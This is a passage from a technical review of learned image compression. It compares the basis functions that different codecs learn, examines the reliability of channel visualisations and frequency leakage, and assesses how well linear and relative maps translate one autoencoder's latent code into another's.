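| Haar | (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) |
| Walsh-Hadamard | (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| DCT | (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 0.41, −0.41, −1) | (1, −1, −1, 1) and (0.41, −1, 1, −0.41) |

The Haar and Walsh-Hadamard families have the same coarse patterns. Their fine patterns span the same plane, because adding or subtracting the two Haar patterns gives the two Walsh-Hadamard ones, but the best match between individual fine patterns has a correlation of only 0.71. If the two codecs matched these families exactly, they would have the same coarse basis functions, but their fine ones would be different functions that span the same subspace.

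Theory allows this outcome. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95 that falls off geometrically with distance, both fine Haar patterns have a variance of 0.050, and the Walsh-Hadamard ones have variances of 0.049 and 0.051. Haar then needs about 0.0002 bit more per fine coefficient than Walsh-Hadamard, too small a difference to affect which one training produces. Haar may do better on sharp edges because its fine patterns are more localised.

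*Efficient Learned Wavelet Image and Video Coding* (Meyer, Prativadhibhayankaram and Kaup, 2024) reports a closer match between two different designs. Its codec separates every second pixel from its neighbours. A small network predicts one half of the pixels from the other, and the codec keeps the prediction errors. Another network then uses those errors to adjust the remaining half. If the prediction copies the neighbour and the adjustment adds half the error, a pair $(a,b)$ becomes its difference $a-b$ and its average $(a+b)/2$, which is the Haar transform. The trained codec's 13 impulse responses closely resembled Haar patterns, although training could have moved the networks far from the Haar transform.

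Meyer and colleagues then compared these responses with the brightness channels of a codec Prativadibhayankaram and colleagues published in 2023. That codec has no wavelet structure and was trained on different images with a different loss. Some of its channels responded to the same structures as the wavelet codec, with exact matches at the wavelet's coarsest level. This agreement is more surprising than agreement between two versions of the same network, but the researchers again judged it by eye, using a single photograph.

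The wavelet codec also suggests that changing the entropy model, which is separate from the encoder and decoder, can change what they learn. The usual entropy model decodes the coarsest map one number at a time, predicting each from its decoded neighbours. Meyer and colleagues replaced it with a faster model that decodes the map in four steps, and trained the codec again. After retraining, the maps meant for the finest detail held the coarse content of the image, and the map meant for the coarse average was among the emptiest. The retrained codec also compressed significantly worse. The two codecs organised the image very differently even though they had the same kind of encoder. Each was trained only once, however, so the difference could be due to chance.

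### How far to trust the pictures

The separately decoded pictures add up only roughly to the normal output. The table lists the codecs from the weakest compressor to the strongest, with the squared errors that Duan and colleagues measured for each and the equivalent PSNR in brackets.

| Codec | Decoding each channel separately | Decoding each position separately |
|---|---|---|
| Factorized prior (2016) | 0.0026 (25.9 dB) | 0.0006 (32.2 dB) |
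| Scale hyperprior (2018) | 0.0026 (25.9 dB) | 0.0004 (34.0 dB) |
| Joint autoregressive and hierarchical prior (2018) | 0.0022 (26.6 dB) | 0.0015 (28.2 dB) |
| Cheng2020 | 0.0037 (24.3 dB) | 0.0031 (25.1 dB) |
| Chen and colleagues (2021) | 0.0045 (23.5 dB) | 0.0046 (23.4 dB) |

For comparison, Kalmykov and colleagues report that a factorized-prior codec reconstructs photographs at about 35 dB near 1 bpp. Summing its separately decoded channels would therefore introduce roughly eight times as much squared error as compression does at that rate.

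The two strongest codecs, which Duan and colleagues likened to Haar and Walsh-Hadamard patterns, are also the least additive. The most specific resemblances therefore come from the codecs whose single-channel pictures are least reliable. Positions barely interact in the two oldest codecs but interact much more in the newer ones, perhaps because attention layers combine information from distant parts of the image. Duan and colleagues measured this interaction on only one photograph because decoding every position separately takes so long.

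The comparison also has no numerical score for how closely the patterns match. In the four-pixel table, every DCT pattern has a correlation of at least 0.92 with one of the Walsh-Hadamard patterns, so it is hard to tell the two families apart by eye. Duan and colleagues had seen Haar wavelets in Cheng2020, but in 2023 Prativadibhayankaram and colleagues saw DCT-like patterns both there and in their own codec. They planned to develop a numerical measure of the similarity in later work.

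A null baseline is missing too, and it matters because the architecture could produce such patterns by itself. These decoders enlarge the image in stages, usually doubling its height and width each time. Suppose each stage turns a number $v$ into either $(v, v)$ or $(v, -v)$. Two such stages turn a 1 into one of four rows:

$$(1,1,1,1), \quad (1,1,-1,-1), \quad (1,-1,1,-1), \quad (1,-1,-1,1).$$

These are the four Walsh-Hadamard patterns. Real stages have wider filters and many channels, so an untrained decoder won't necessarily produce them this cleanly. But all five codecs enlarge the image in stages, and part of the similarity between their basis functions could come from that shared design. Decoding single channels of untrained networks would show how much of the similarity arises without training.

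Duan and colleagues did not retrain any codec with a new seed, so we can't tell whether two codecs of different design resemble each other less than two runs of the same design do.

### Brightness and colour

Duan and colleagues concluded from the decoded channels that the encoder first separates brightness from colour and then breaks each into patterns. In the 2021 codec, for example, the channels ranked 7th, 14th and 22nd by bit rate held colour, and most of the others held brightness.

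Only codecs that receive red, green and blue together can provide evidence that the separation of brightness from colour is learned. JPEG AI cannot, because it converts the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels before any network processes it, and halves the resolution of the colour channels (Bergmann, Brand and Riess, 2025, *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images*). The codec that Prativadibhayankaram and colleagues published in 2023 cannot either, because it has one branch for brightness and another for colour, so the clean split in its channels follows from its design.

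Prativadibhayankaram and colleagues decoded Cheng2020, which receives red, green and blue, and found that some channels mixed colour with structure. The same group later built SLIC, which divides a modified Cheng2020 into two branches (Prativadibhayankaram, Panda and colleagues, *SLIC*, 2024). For *A Study on the Effect of Color Spaces in Learned Image Compression*, they trained three versions of SLIC. Two convert the image to brightness and colour first, and the third takes red, green and blue in a single branch. In all three, the top channel held the coarse content of the photograph. In the single-branch version, the other channels mixed colour and structure.

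The single-branch version, which mixes brightness and colour, compressed images better than the version with separate branches. Compared with the reference software for the VVC video standard, it used 13.1% fewer bits at equal structural similarity and 18.0% fewer at equal colour accuracy, while the version with separate branches used 7.5% and 4.7% fewer. However, the single-branch network is larger and needs 3.2 times as many operations per pixel, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing helps.

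The theory of the KLT can explain why the top channel is clean and others are mixed. Take two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.95, and a correlation of 0.9 between any two colours at the same pixel. If the two kinds of correlation combine by multiplication, the patterns have these variances:

| Pattern | Variance |
|---|---|
| Brightness, averaged over both pixels | 5.46 |
| Colour, averaged over both pixels (two patterns) | 0.195 each |
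| Brightness, difference between the pixels | 0.14 |
| Colour, difference between the pixels (two patterns) | 0.005 each |

Blending average brightness equally with average colour would add about 0.73 bit per coefficient, so training should keep them separate. Blending average colour with the *difference* in brightness would add only about 0.01 bit, because their variances are similar. We should therefore expect every codec to have a separate channel for coarse brightness, while the channels for colour and finer structure may be mixed in some training runs.

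The photograph also affects what these pictures show, because it sets the strength of each impulse. None of the single-branch codec's top 48 channels showed any colour with a greyscale photograph, but many did with a colour version of it, and the second channel reflected the blue sky that fills much of the scene. A fair comparison of two codecs must therefore use the same photographs for both.

### A few channels carry most of the picture

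Codecs of different design also concentrate the image in a few channels. In *ISCS*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) removed one channel at a time from MLIC+, a 320-channel codec. Removing the most important channel lowered PSNR by 16.2 dB on the JPEG AI test images and by 11.5 dB on the Kodak photographs, so the squared error rose 42-fold and 14-fold. Removing the second most important channel lowered PSNR by 6.0 and 3.4 dB, and removing the ninth lowered it by 2.2 and 1.2 dB. The five most important channels ranked in the same order on both sets of images.

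Similarly, the bias-free codec of Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues never needed more than 60% of its channels. They considered further channels unnecessary once PSNR varied by less than 0.05 dB over ten successive additions.

But concentration is weak evidence that two codecs share basis functions, because any transform that removes most of the correlation between pixels concentrates the image. The Haar and Walsh-Hadamard transforms do so almost equally well, even though their fine patterns differ. So MLIC+ and the bias-free codec could have similar importance curves but learn different patterns in their less important channels.

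One channel in MLIC+ has no counterpart in the bias-free codec. It uses few bits and hardly varies between images, yet removing it lowers reconstruction quality by 2.4 dB on the JPEG AI images. Wang and colleagues traced the channel to an unusually large bias in the encoder's last layer and suggested that it carries something constant, such as overall tone. In a bias-free network, every channel scales with the image, so none can stay constant when the image gets brighter. Removing the biases to get exact filters therefore rules out at least one operation that an ordinary codec uses.

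### Differences in fine detail

Kalmykov and colleagues sent DCT waves through eight learned codecs and measured gain (how much of a wave survives) and leakage (the share of the output at other frequencies). They tested all the waves together in one image. The table gives averages over the highest quarter of the frequencies, with each codec at its available setting nearest 1 bpp.

| Codec, from lowest gain to highest | Gain | Leakage | bpp |
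|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prior, without the autoregressive part | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Factorized prior | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Scale hyperprior | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.13 |
| Cheng2020-Attention | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Cheng2020-Anchor | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| Joint autoregressive and hierarchical prior | 0.23 | 0.84 | 1.24 |
| TCM | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| FTIC | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.11 |

The six older codecs nearly erase the finest waves, while TCM and FTIC, two newer codecs with transformer layers, mostly preserve them. Differences in bit rate don't explain this, since TCM uses fewer bits than five of the six. The hand-designed formats JPEG, JPEG XL and WebP have leakage of at most 0.15 in the same band.

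The older codecs don't add much more false detail than the newer ones. If we combine the averages for the factorized-prior codec, its false patterns have about 4% of the original wave's energy, compared with about 2% for FTIC. The two codecs differ mainly in whether they keep or discard the wave.

Duan and colleagues found similar basis functions across training losses, but an adversarial loss can change how a codec treats fine detail. HiFiC was trained partly with such a loss, which penalizes restored images that a second network can distinguish from real ones. Its median leakage was 0.62, and where it lost the original waves it produced structured texture, whereas the codecs trained on squared error produced a smooth blur.

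All these measurements come from artificial images, but designs also differ on photographs. Lieberman, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Image Compression*, trained two designs on the same photographs to minimise squared error, then measured how the error was spread over frequencies in models with nearly equal PSNR. The scale hyperprior codec distorted high frequencies more than medium ones, while ELIC, a newer codec, spread its error fairly evenly. As the bit rate fell, the hyperprior codec distorted the highest frequencies first and then progressively lower ones. ELIC first distorted all frequencies evenly and then low frequencies more.

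These differences are compatible with the similar basis functions that Duan and colleagues saw. Four of their five codecs come from the same families as the six older models in the table, so their comparison doesn't cover the designs that behave most differently. They also looked only at the 24 channels with the highest bit rates. When the 256 DCT patterns of a 16×16 block are ordered from coarse to fine, the first 24 contain no wave above half the maximum frequency, whereas Kalmykov and colleagues averaged over the top quarter. Two codecs could therefore have the same 24 leading basis functions and still treat the finest waves in opposite ways.

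The six older codecs all fail in the highest frequency band and differ mainly in the low and middle bands. Cheng2020-Anchor, for instance, reproduced the lowest frequencies almost perfectly, but its median leakage over all frequencies was the highest of the eight. So even if these codecs share coarse patterns, they stop reproducing waves at different frequencies.

### Why averaged filters work when probe responses fail

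Kalmykov and colleagues measured fixed linear responses on test waves. On photographs, these responses overestimated the squared error by a factor of 8 to 44, equivalent to a PSNR 9 to 16 dB too low. However, the averaged Jacobians that Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used, also fixed and linear, came close to their network at low bit rates.

One reason is that the averaged Jacobians come from photographs. An image made of waves of equal strength is very unlike a photograph, where fine detail is usually much weaker than coarse structure. The codec never learned to restore such an image, so its response to it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

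The two methods also handle rounding differently. If a codec stores a wave as a single number, 10.4 rounds to 10, which is a gain of 0.96, but 0.4 rounds to 0, which is a gain of zero, so no fixed gain describes both cases. The averaged-filter codec avoids this problem because it rounds between its fixed encoder and fixed decoder. Rounding probably also explains why the test waves made JPEG look too accurate, since strong waves survive rounding but the weak fine detail in a photograph often doesn't.

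Predicting a codec's error is also much harder than imitating its output. If the restored image differs from the original by 0.1% of the energy, an approximation of the codec that is off by another 1% still produces a similar image. But if the two errors are unrelated, the approximation's total error is about eleven times the codec's. An averaged filter can therefore be useful for compression and still predict fine distortions badly.

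An autoencoder from outside compression gives another sign that fixed filters work less well for fine detail. In *Toward Diffusible High-Dimensional Latent Spaces*, Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DC-AE, a 128-channel autoencoder used by image generators. They removed high frequencies from 50,000 images and measured the energy in the code. The high-frequency energy in the code rose as they restored more fine detail, but fell when they restored the finest detail. In a linear encoder, that extra detail should add energy on average, because different frequencies in photographs are nearly uncorrelated. Lai and colleagues suspect that the finest detail shows up as lower frequencies in the code and uses up capacity. DC-AE is only one network and was not built to minimise bits, so the result doesn't show whether codecs share this behaviour.

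### Different designs or different training runs?

Kalmykov and colleagues tested models that others had released. Each model came from a single training run, so a difference between two of them could be due to their designs or to chance.

The two Cheng2020 models have closely related designs and performed almost identically on 115 photographs, with 36.5 and 36.4 dB at 0.82 bpp. But on single waves at the highest quality setting, the median squared error was 0.65 for the Anchor model and 0.05 for the Attention model, where 1 is roughly the error of discarding the wave.

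The Anchor model was also erratic. It restored one pattern of grey stripes with an error of 0.002, but on the next finer pattern the error reached 19,000 before the codec clipped its output to valid pixel values. The restored image contained a patch of colour although the input was entirely grey, so this decoder doesn't always separate brightness from colour. In a search of 5,740 images of buildings and textures, the researchers found a few, such as lace and the slats of a façade, that caused similar failures.

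Much of the difference seems to come from chance, or at least from something other than the design. As a control, Kalmykov and colleagues briefly trained only the decoders further, to minimise squared error on ordinary photographs. This removed nearly the whole gap between the two models. Median leakage on the combined test image fell from 0.77 to 0.14 in the Anchor model and from 0.30 to 0.14 in the Attention model, while PSNR hardly changed. They chose the stopping point that gave the least leakage, so the agreement at 0.14 may be partly luck.

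The same control did not close the gap between older and newer codecs. The factorized-prior codec fell only from 0.46 to 0.38, while TCM and FTIC stayed below 0.01. That gap is more likely to reflect the designs, although the control left the encoders unchanged and so couldn't correct any chance differences between them.

The experiment by Lieberman and colleagues separates the effect of design from chance a little better. They trained each design at several values of lambda, so each design had several separately trained networks. At matched quality, the hyperprior networks concentrated their error at high frequencies at all three levels they compared, and the ELIC networks did not. A chance difference between single runs would be unlikely to repeat this way. However, they measured errors in the restored images, which can differ even when the basis functions match.

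Codecs of different design may also agree more as they improve. For Gaussian data, the best possible codec gives every frequency it keeps the same squared error, and drops those whose variance is below that error. ELIC was closer to this pattern than the weaker hyperprior codec. Among the eight codecs that Kalmykov and colleagues tested on photographs, those with higher PSNR generally had lower leakage (rank correlation −0.93). Some of the disagreement between designs could therefore arise because older codecs are further from the optimum than newer ones. But the trend depends heavily on TCM and FTIC. Both use transformer layers, so their similar treatment of fine detail could also come from shared design features.

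## Can one autoencoder's code be translated into another's?

For ordinary autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, a rotation or a linear map turns most of one network's code into the other's. The two codes therefore hold much of the same information, but the experiments don't show whether the networks share individual filters. For learned codecs, one research group has reported that a small adapter can connect one codec's encoder to another's decoder, but the abstract doesn't give the adapter's size or the loss in quality.

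### Some translation always exists

Anyone can translate the code of network A into the code of network B by decoding it with A and encoding the resulting image with B:

$$y_B \approx E_B(D_A(y_A)),$$

where $E$ is an encoder and $D$ a decoder. This works for any two autoencoders that restore images well. It even works for JPEG and a learned codec that have no filter in common, so the mere existence of a translation tells us nothing about shared operations. What matters is how simple the translation can be.

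Translating through pixels uses two whole networks. If a single matrix can replace both, the two codes must be organised in a similar way. Codes can contain exactly the same information and still be organised differently. Suppose one codec stores the sum and difference of two pixels, scaled to equal variance, and another stores the length and angle of the arrow those two values form. For Gaussian pixels, the best linear map from length and angle back to sum and difference recovers only 24% of the variance.

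A linear map can always translate perfectly between the codes of two fully trained linear autoencoders, even if their filters differ. A good linear map between two nonlinear networks is therefore evidence that they bend the space of images in similar ways, but not that they use the same filters.

### Stitching and alignment maps

To stitch two networks together, a researcher encodes an image with A, applies an alignment map $T$, and decodes the result with B:

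$$\hat{x} = D_B(T(E_A(x))).$$

The researcher fits $T$ on a set of anchors, which are images that both encoders have processed. The researcher can then measure success by comparing the translated code with B's own code for the same image, or by comparing the restored image with the original. These measures can disagree because changes along some directions in the code may barely affect the decoder's output.

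The table lists the usual maps from most to least restrictive. The third column gives the number of adjustable values for a code of 500 numbers.

| Map | What it can do | Adjustable values | What a perfect fit would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 | The same code numbers in the same places |
| Permutation with signs | Reorder numbers and flip their signs | 0 (only a choice of order and signs) | The same code numbers, up to order and sign |
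| Rotation | Mix numbers, keeping all lengths and angles | 124,750 | The same information, possibly from different filters |
| Linear | Mix and stretch in any way | 250,000 | As above, with different scaling |
| Affine | The same, plus a constant | 250,500 | As above, with a different zero point |

"Rotation" here includes reflections. Each map can do everything the maps above it can, so the fit to the anchors never gets worse further down the table. The size of each improvement helps show how the two networks differ. For instance, if a rotation fits the anchors much better than a permutation, the networks mix the same information in different ways.

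More flexible maps can also fit anchors by chance. With 1,000 anchors, a linear map between two unrelated codes of 500 numbers would explain about half the variance on the anchors and none on new images. A fair test therefore needs images outside the anchor set.

The standard way to find the best rotation is called Procrustes analysis, and it takes four steps:

1. Write the anchors' codes from network A as the rows of a matrix $X$, and their codes from network B as the rows of $Y$, in the same order.
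2. Compute $M = X^{\top}Y$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is large if number $i$ of the first code and number $j$ of the second tend to be large together.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition $M = USV^{\top}$.
4. Drop the strengths $S$ and keep $R = UV^{\top}$.

This $R$ minimises the squared error $\lVert XR - Y\rVert^2$ among all rotations. Expanding the square gives $\lVert X\rVert^2 + \lVert Y\rVert^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^{\top}M)$. Only the last term depends on $R$, and it equals $-2\,\mathrm{tr}(S\,V^{\top}R^{\top}U)$. The matrix $V^{\top}R^{\top}U$ is a rotation, so its diagonal entries are at most 1, and they all equal 1 when $R = UV^{\top}$.

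The two-pixel codecs are small enough to check by hand. Network A stores the scaled sum and difference, and network B stores the raw pixels. Take the pixel pairs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ as anchors. Then

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt2 & 0 \\ 0 & \sqrt2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \sqrt2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

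Multiplying the code $(s,d)$ by $R$ gives $\left(\frac{s+d}{\sqrt2}, \frac{s-d}{\sqrt2}\right)$, which is $(a,b)$. All four entries of $R$ have the same absolute value, so each number in one code depends equally on both numbers in the other. If the two networks had stored the same numbers in a different order or with flipped signs, each row of $R$ would contain one zero and one entry equal to 1 or −1.

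### Two seeds of the same autoencoder

In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023), Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues applied these maps to convolutional autoencoders. For each of four datasets, they trained two networks that differed only in the seed, fitted the maps on 1,000 anchors, and decoded the translated codes without further training. Each code had 500 numbers. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and the two CIFAR datasets (small colour photographs). Each table cell gives the cosine similarity between the translated and target codes, followed by the mean squared error of the restored image.

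| Dataset | No map | Rotation | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.09 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.94 / 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.90 / 0.04 | 0.93 / 0.04 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 / 0.34 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.05 | 0.96 / 0.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.34 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.96 / 0.05 |

The second decoder can't use the first network's code directly. Rotating the code first raises the cosine similarity on CIFAR-10 from 0.30 to 0.94 and lowers the reconstruction error from 0.34 to 0.06. So the two nonlinear networks organise most of their information in nearly the same way, apart from a rotation.

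But fine detail can differ greatly even with a cosine of 0.94. In the earlier example of a four-pixel block, the average brightness has a variance of 3.80 out of a total of 4. If a translation got that average exactly right and replaced the other three numbers with unrelated values of the same size, its overall cosine similarity would still be 0.95. The restored images are also poor by compression standards. An error of 0.05 corresponds to a PSNR of 13 dB if pixels run from 0 to 1, or 19 dB if they run from −1 to 1. The comparison doesn't include the second network's error on its own codes, so we can't tell how much of this error comes from stitching.

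The experiment also can't show whether the networks share individual code numbers, because none of the maps was a permutation. Two networks with identical filters in a different order would fail without a map, just as these did. The fitted rotations could help settle this, because a typical entry in a random rotation of 500 dimensions has a size of about 0.045, whereas a permutation has one entry of size 1 in every row. The bilinear autoencoders discussed earlier did partly match at the level of individual code numbers.

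### Are the codes really rotated copies?

Maiorca and colleagues concluded that the codes of image autoencoders differ by more than a rotation, because affine maps did better on every dataset. Some details of how they fitted the maps weaken this conclusion.

Before fitting, they shifted and scaled every code number to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the anchors, and they undid this for the target code afterwards. Their "rotation" therefore also stretches individual numbers, which can make the fit worse. For example, a plain rotation is exact for the two-pixel codecs without scaling. But after scaling, the sum and difference have equal variance and no correlation, so no rotation can turn them into the raw pixels, which still have a correlation of 0.95. The best one has an overall similarity of only 0.81.

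The scaling also makes the best constant term zero, so an affine map can't fit the anchors better than a linear one. Yet the affine maps scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the linear maps on all four datasets, probably because Maiorca and colleagues computed the linear maps exactly by least squares but trained the affine maps by gradient descent, which may have stopped before it overfitted. With 500 inputs and 1,000 anchors, a least-squares map should have about twice the error of the best linear map on new images.

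A related test suggests that overfitting is a real problem. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis that collects this line of work, tests the same maps as connections between image encoders and classifiers. The linear map's accuracy drops sharply at around 700 to 800 anchors and then recovers. Least squares typically does this when the number of anchors is close to the number of inputs, and several common image encoders produce codes of 768 numbers. The best rotation has the highest median accuracy from about 300 anchors on.

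Even so, the linear maps were probably far from rotations. When Maiorca and colleagues replaced each linear map with the nearest rotation, the cosine similarity fell to 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on MNIST, well below what Procrustes analysis achieved. The linear maps must therefore stretch some directions much more than others, perhaps those in which the codes hardly vary. On MNIST the reconstruction error stayed at 0.02 with all the maps, so the decoder seems to make little use of those directions. An MNIST image has only 784 pixels, so a code of 500 numbers is probably much longer than it needs to be.

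The answer also depends on the training. In another version of the experiment, the decoders were trained on codes scaled to length 1, and rotations reached a cosine similarity of 0.96 to 0.99. The CIFAR-10 codes in that version had a similarity of 0.62 even without a map, but the reconstruction error was 0.46, so a code with fairly high cosine similarity can still produce a useless image.

### Codes made of similarities

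Another approach avoids fitting a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, replaced each image's code with a list of its similarities to the anchors:

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(E(x), E(a_1)),\; \cos(E(x), E(a_2)),\; \ldots\big).$$

Suppose an image has the code $(3,1)$ and two anchors have the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The image's relative code is then $(0.95, 0.32)$. Rotating or enlarging all three codes together leaves the relative code unchanged, but doubling only the first number of each code changes it to $(0.99, 0.16)$. If two networks' codes differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, their relative codes are identical, and a decoder trained on one network's relative codes should work with the other's.

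Moschella and colleagues got the idea from plotting autoencoder codes. They trained the same autoencoder several times on MNIST, with a code of only two numbers so that they could plot it directly. The plots differed, but the distances between images were nearly the same in each.

They then trained ordinary autoencoders and autoencoders whose decoders received relative codes, using five seeds for each dataset. They swapped encoders and decoders between seeds. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

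| Autoencoder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, own decoder | 0.66 | 1.57 | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| Ordinary, another seed's decoder | 97.79 | 120.54 | 86.74 | 97.17 |
| Relative, own decoder | 1.18 | 3.59 | 2.83 | 3.50 |
| Relative, another seed's decoder | 2.83 | 6.37 | 5.39 | 18.03 |

In the original paper's table, the error when decoders were swapped was 35 times lower with relative codes than with ordinary codes on MNIST, but only 5 times lower on CIFAR-100. For the variational autoencoders in the same experiment, it was 5 to 7 times lower. The paper described the improvement as "up to two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold, which is much more than the table shows. Maiorca's 2026 thesis reprints these results and correctly describes the error as between 5 and 35 times lower.

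The loss from stitching would be substantial for compression, although Moschella and colleagues called the stitched reconstructions "almost indistinguishable" from the unstitched ones. Across both kinds of autoencoder, switching to another seed's decoder multiplied the error by 1.8 to 5.2, a loss of 2.5 to 7.1 dB. Even the smallest loss is larger than the 2.16 dB by which an early learned codec beat JPEG in the example at the start. Using relative codes had already multiplied the error by 1.5 to 2.3 before any decoders were switched.

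These networks learned to work with relative codes during training, so their compatibility comes partly from the training method. Relative codes don't change when the original codes rotate, so successful stitching can't show whether two encoders use the same filters. The variational autoencoders are the closest to codecs because their training loss favours particular axes. Exchanging their decoders without a map also failed, but typically produced a plausible picture of the wrong thing. This doesn't rule out shared axes, since the encoders could use the same axes in a different order.

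### No single kind of map fits every case

*From Bricks to Bridges* (Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) tried several alternatives to cosine similarity for comparing an image with the anchors. Euclidean distance stays the same under rotations and shifts. Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in two codes, stays the same under shifts, reordering and sign changes, but not under most rotations. The codes $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ are 1 apart by both measures. After a 45-degree rotation, their Euclidean distance is still 1, but their Manhattan distance is 1.41.

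Both distances would agree perfectly across seeds if two networks had the same filters in a different order, but only the Euclidean distances would if one code were a rotated copy of the other. Comparing the two distances therefore gives evidence about whether networks share individual code numbers, which fitting a rotation does not determine.

Cannistraci and colleagues trained four autoencoder designs, two ordinary and two variational, with five seeds each. One design of each kind kept its code as a small stack of maps, as a codec does, and the other flattened it into a list. They then correlated the relative codes across seeds. The measure that gave the highest correlation differed between designs and between datasets, and they concluded that no single class of transformations relates networks trained from different seeds. They presented this as a challenge to the earlier assumption that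 the codes differ mainly by angle-preserving transformations.

The result is a good reason not to generalise from one pair of networks, but it is weaker evidence about which transformations relate the codes. In codes with many numbers, Manhattan and Euclidean distances tend to rise and fall together, so Manhattan distances can correlate strongly across seeds even when the codes differ by a rotation. The preferred measure also changed with the number of anchors while the networks stayed the same, so the ranking of the measures depends partly on how the researchers sampled the codes.

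### Distances measured through the decoder

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, measured distances by their effect on the decoded image. They draw a straight line between the code of an image and the code of an anchor, decode evenly spaced points $\gamma_0, \gamma_1, \ldots, \gamma_N$ along it, and add up the changes:

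$$\ell = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert D(\gamma_j) - D(\gamma_{j-1}) \rVert.$$

If one network's code is a linear transformation of another's and its decoder compensates, both networks decode the same images along the line, so $\ell$ is the same. Uneven stretching of the code can change cosine similarity but not $\ell$. A curved path could be shorter than the straight line, but on samples of 100 images, curved and straight path lengths ranked pairs of images almost identically.

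The researchers trained pairs of convolutional autoencoders from different starting weights on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They encoded 10,000 test images with both networks and used a few anchors to find each image's counterpart in the other code. Their method found the counterparts almost perfectly. It needed fewer anchors than cosine similarity did and depended less on which anchors they chose.

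Part of this success follows from good reconstruction alone. If both networks reconstruct images well, both lines start at almost the same picture and end at almost the same anchor picture. If the decoded images faded evenly from one to the other, $\ell$ would be the pixel distance between the two pictures, which is the same for any two good autoencoders. Matching images by their pixel distances to the anchors would show how much the decoders' paths add to this success.

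The stitching experiment is more informative about the codes. Starting from five anchors, Yu and colleagues matched the 10,000 images and fitted a linear map to the pairs. The stitched networks produced almost perfect pictures, while maps fitted directly to five anchors did badly. This suggests that a linear map can work very well with enough data, which fits the suspicion that 1,000 anchors were too few for least squares. But Yu and colleagues showed only example images, so the remaining error is unknown.

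### What changes in a codec

None of these autoencoders was trained to save bits, so in theory the ordinary ones have no preferred axes, and the experimental results are broadly consistent with this. In codecs with a factorized entropy model, mixing patterns uses more bits, so a permutation with sign changes should translate one code into another nearly as well as a rotation, except for patterns with nearly equal variance. The published cross-seed experiments don't test this prediction.

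A permutation also has a practical advantage for codecs because it turns integers into integers. Other mixings generally produce fractions, which the second codec must round again to store the translated code. With fine rounding and similar scales, the second rounding adds about as much squared error as the first, which lowers PSNR by about 3 dB. Decoding to pixels and re-encoding with the second codec can have the same problem.

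A codec's code is a stack of maps, so a natural linear translation mixes the channels at each position, using the same weights at every position. For two codecs with 192 channels, this requires 36,864 weights and 144 multiply-and-add operations per pixel. Decoding with one factorized-prior codec and re-encoding with another instead requires about 2.9 million weights and 73,600 operations per pixel. If the two codecs' filters are slightly offset from each other, the translation would also have to combine neighbouring positions, which requires more weights.

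### Translating between learned codecs

Transcoding is the conversion of a compressed file from one format to another. In *Learned Transcoding for Neural Image Compression*, an abstract from January 2026, Gnutti, Kao and colleagues describe what they present as the first study of transcoding between different learned codecs. They place a "lightweight adapter module" between the encoder of one codec and the decoder of another. The adapter doesn't need the original image, and the weights of both codecs stay unchanged. They tested several pairs of codecs and report strong compression performance with little computation.

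The abstract doesn't give the adapter's size or structure, or how much quality it loses compared with using the second codec alone. Without these details, we can't tell what kind of alignment map the adapter is. It could be close to a matrix that mixes channels, or a small nonlinear network that reorganises the code.

There are two other reasons for caution. Gnutti and colleagues also adjusted the decoder, and in some cases possibly the encoder, using optional components that "significantly improve reconstruction quality", so the adapter alone must leave a noticeable loss. The first code may lack details that the second decoder needs, or it may contain them in a form that the adapter is too simple to rearrange. They also studied conversion from JPEG to learned codecs. JPEG doesn't learn its filters, so if a similar adapter works there too, successful translation doesn't require the two codecs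 to have learned the same filters.

Codes can even be useful to networks that don't restore images. *Bridging Compressed Image Latents and Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kao et al., 2025) connected the codes of learned codecs to language models that accept images. One version left the codec unchanged after it was trained for human viewers. This shows that the codes contain information a language model can use, but it provides little evidence about fine filters, because answering questions about a picture requires much less detail than restoring it.

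The most useful missing detail about Gnutti and colleagues' adapter is its size. If about 37,000 weights were enough to connect two 192-channel codecs with little loss, their codes would have to be close to linear mixtures of each other. An adapter with millions of weights and several nonlinear layers could instead imitate decoding to pixels and re-encoding, which works for any pair of codecs.

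## Have separately trained denoisers, classifiers and language models learned the same features?

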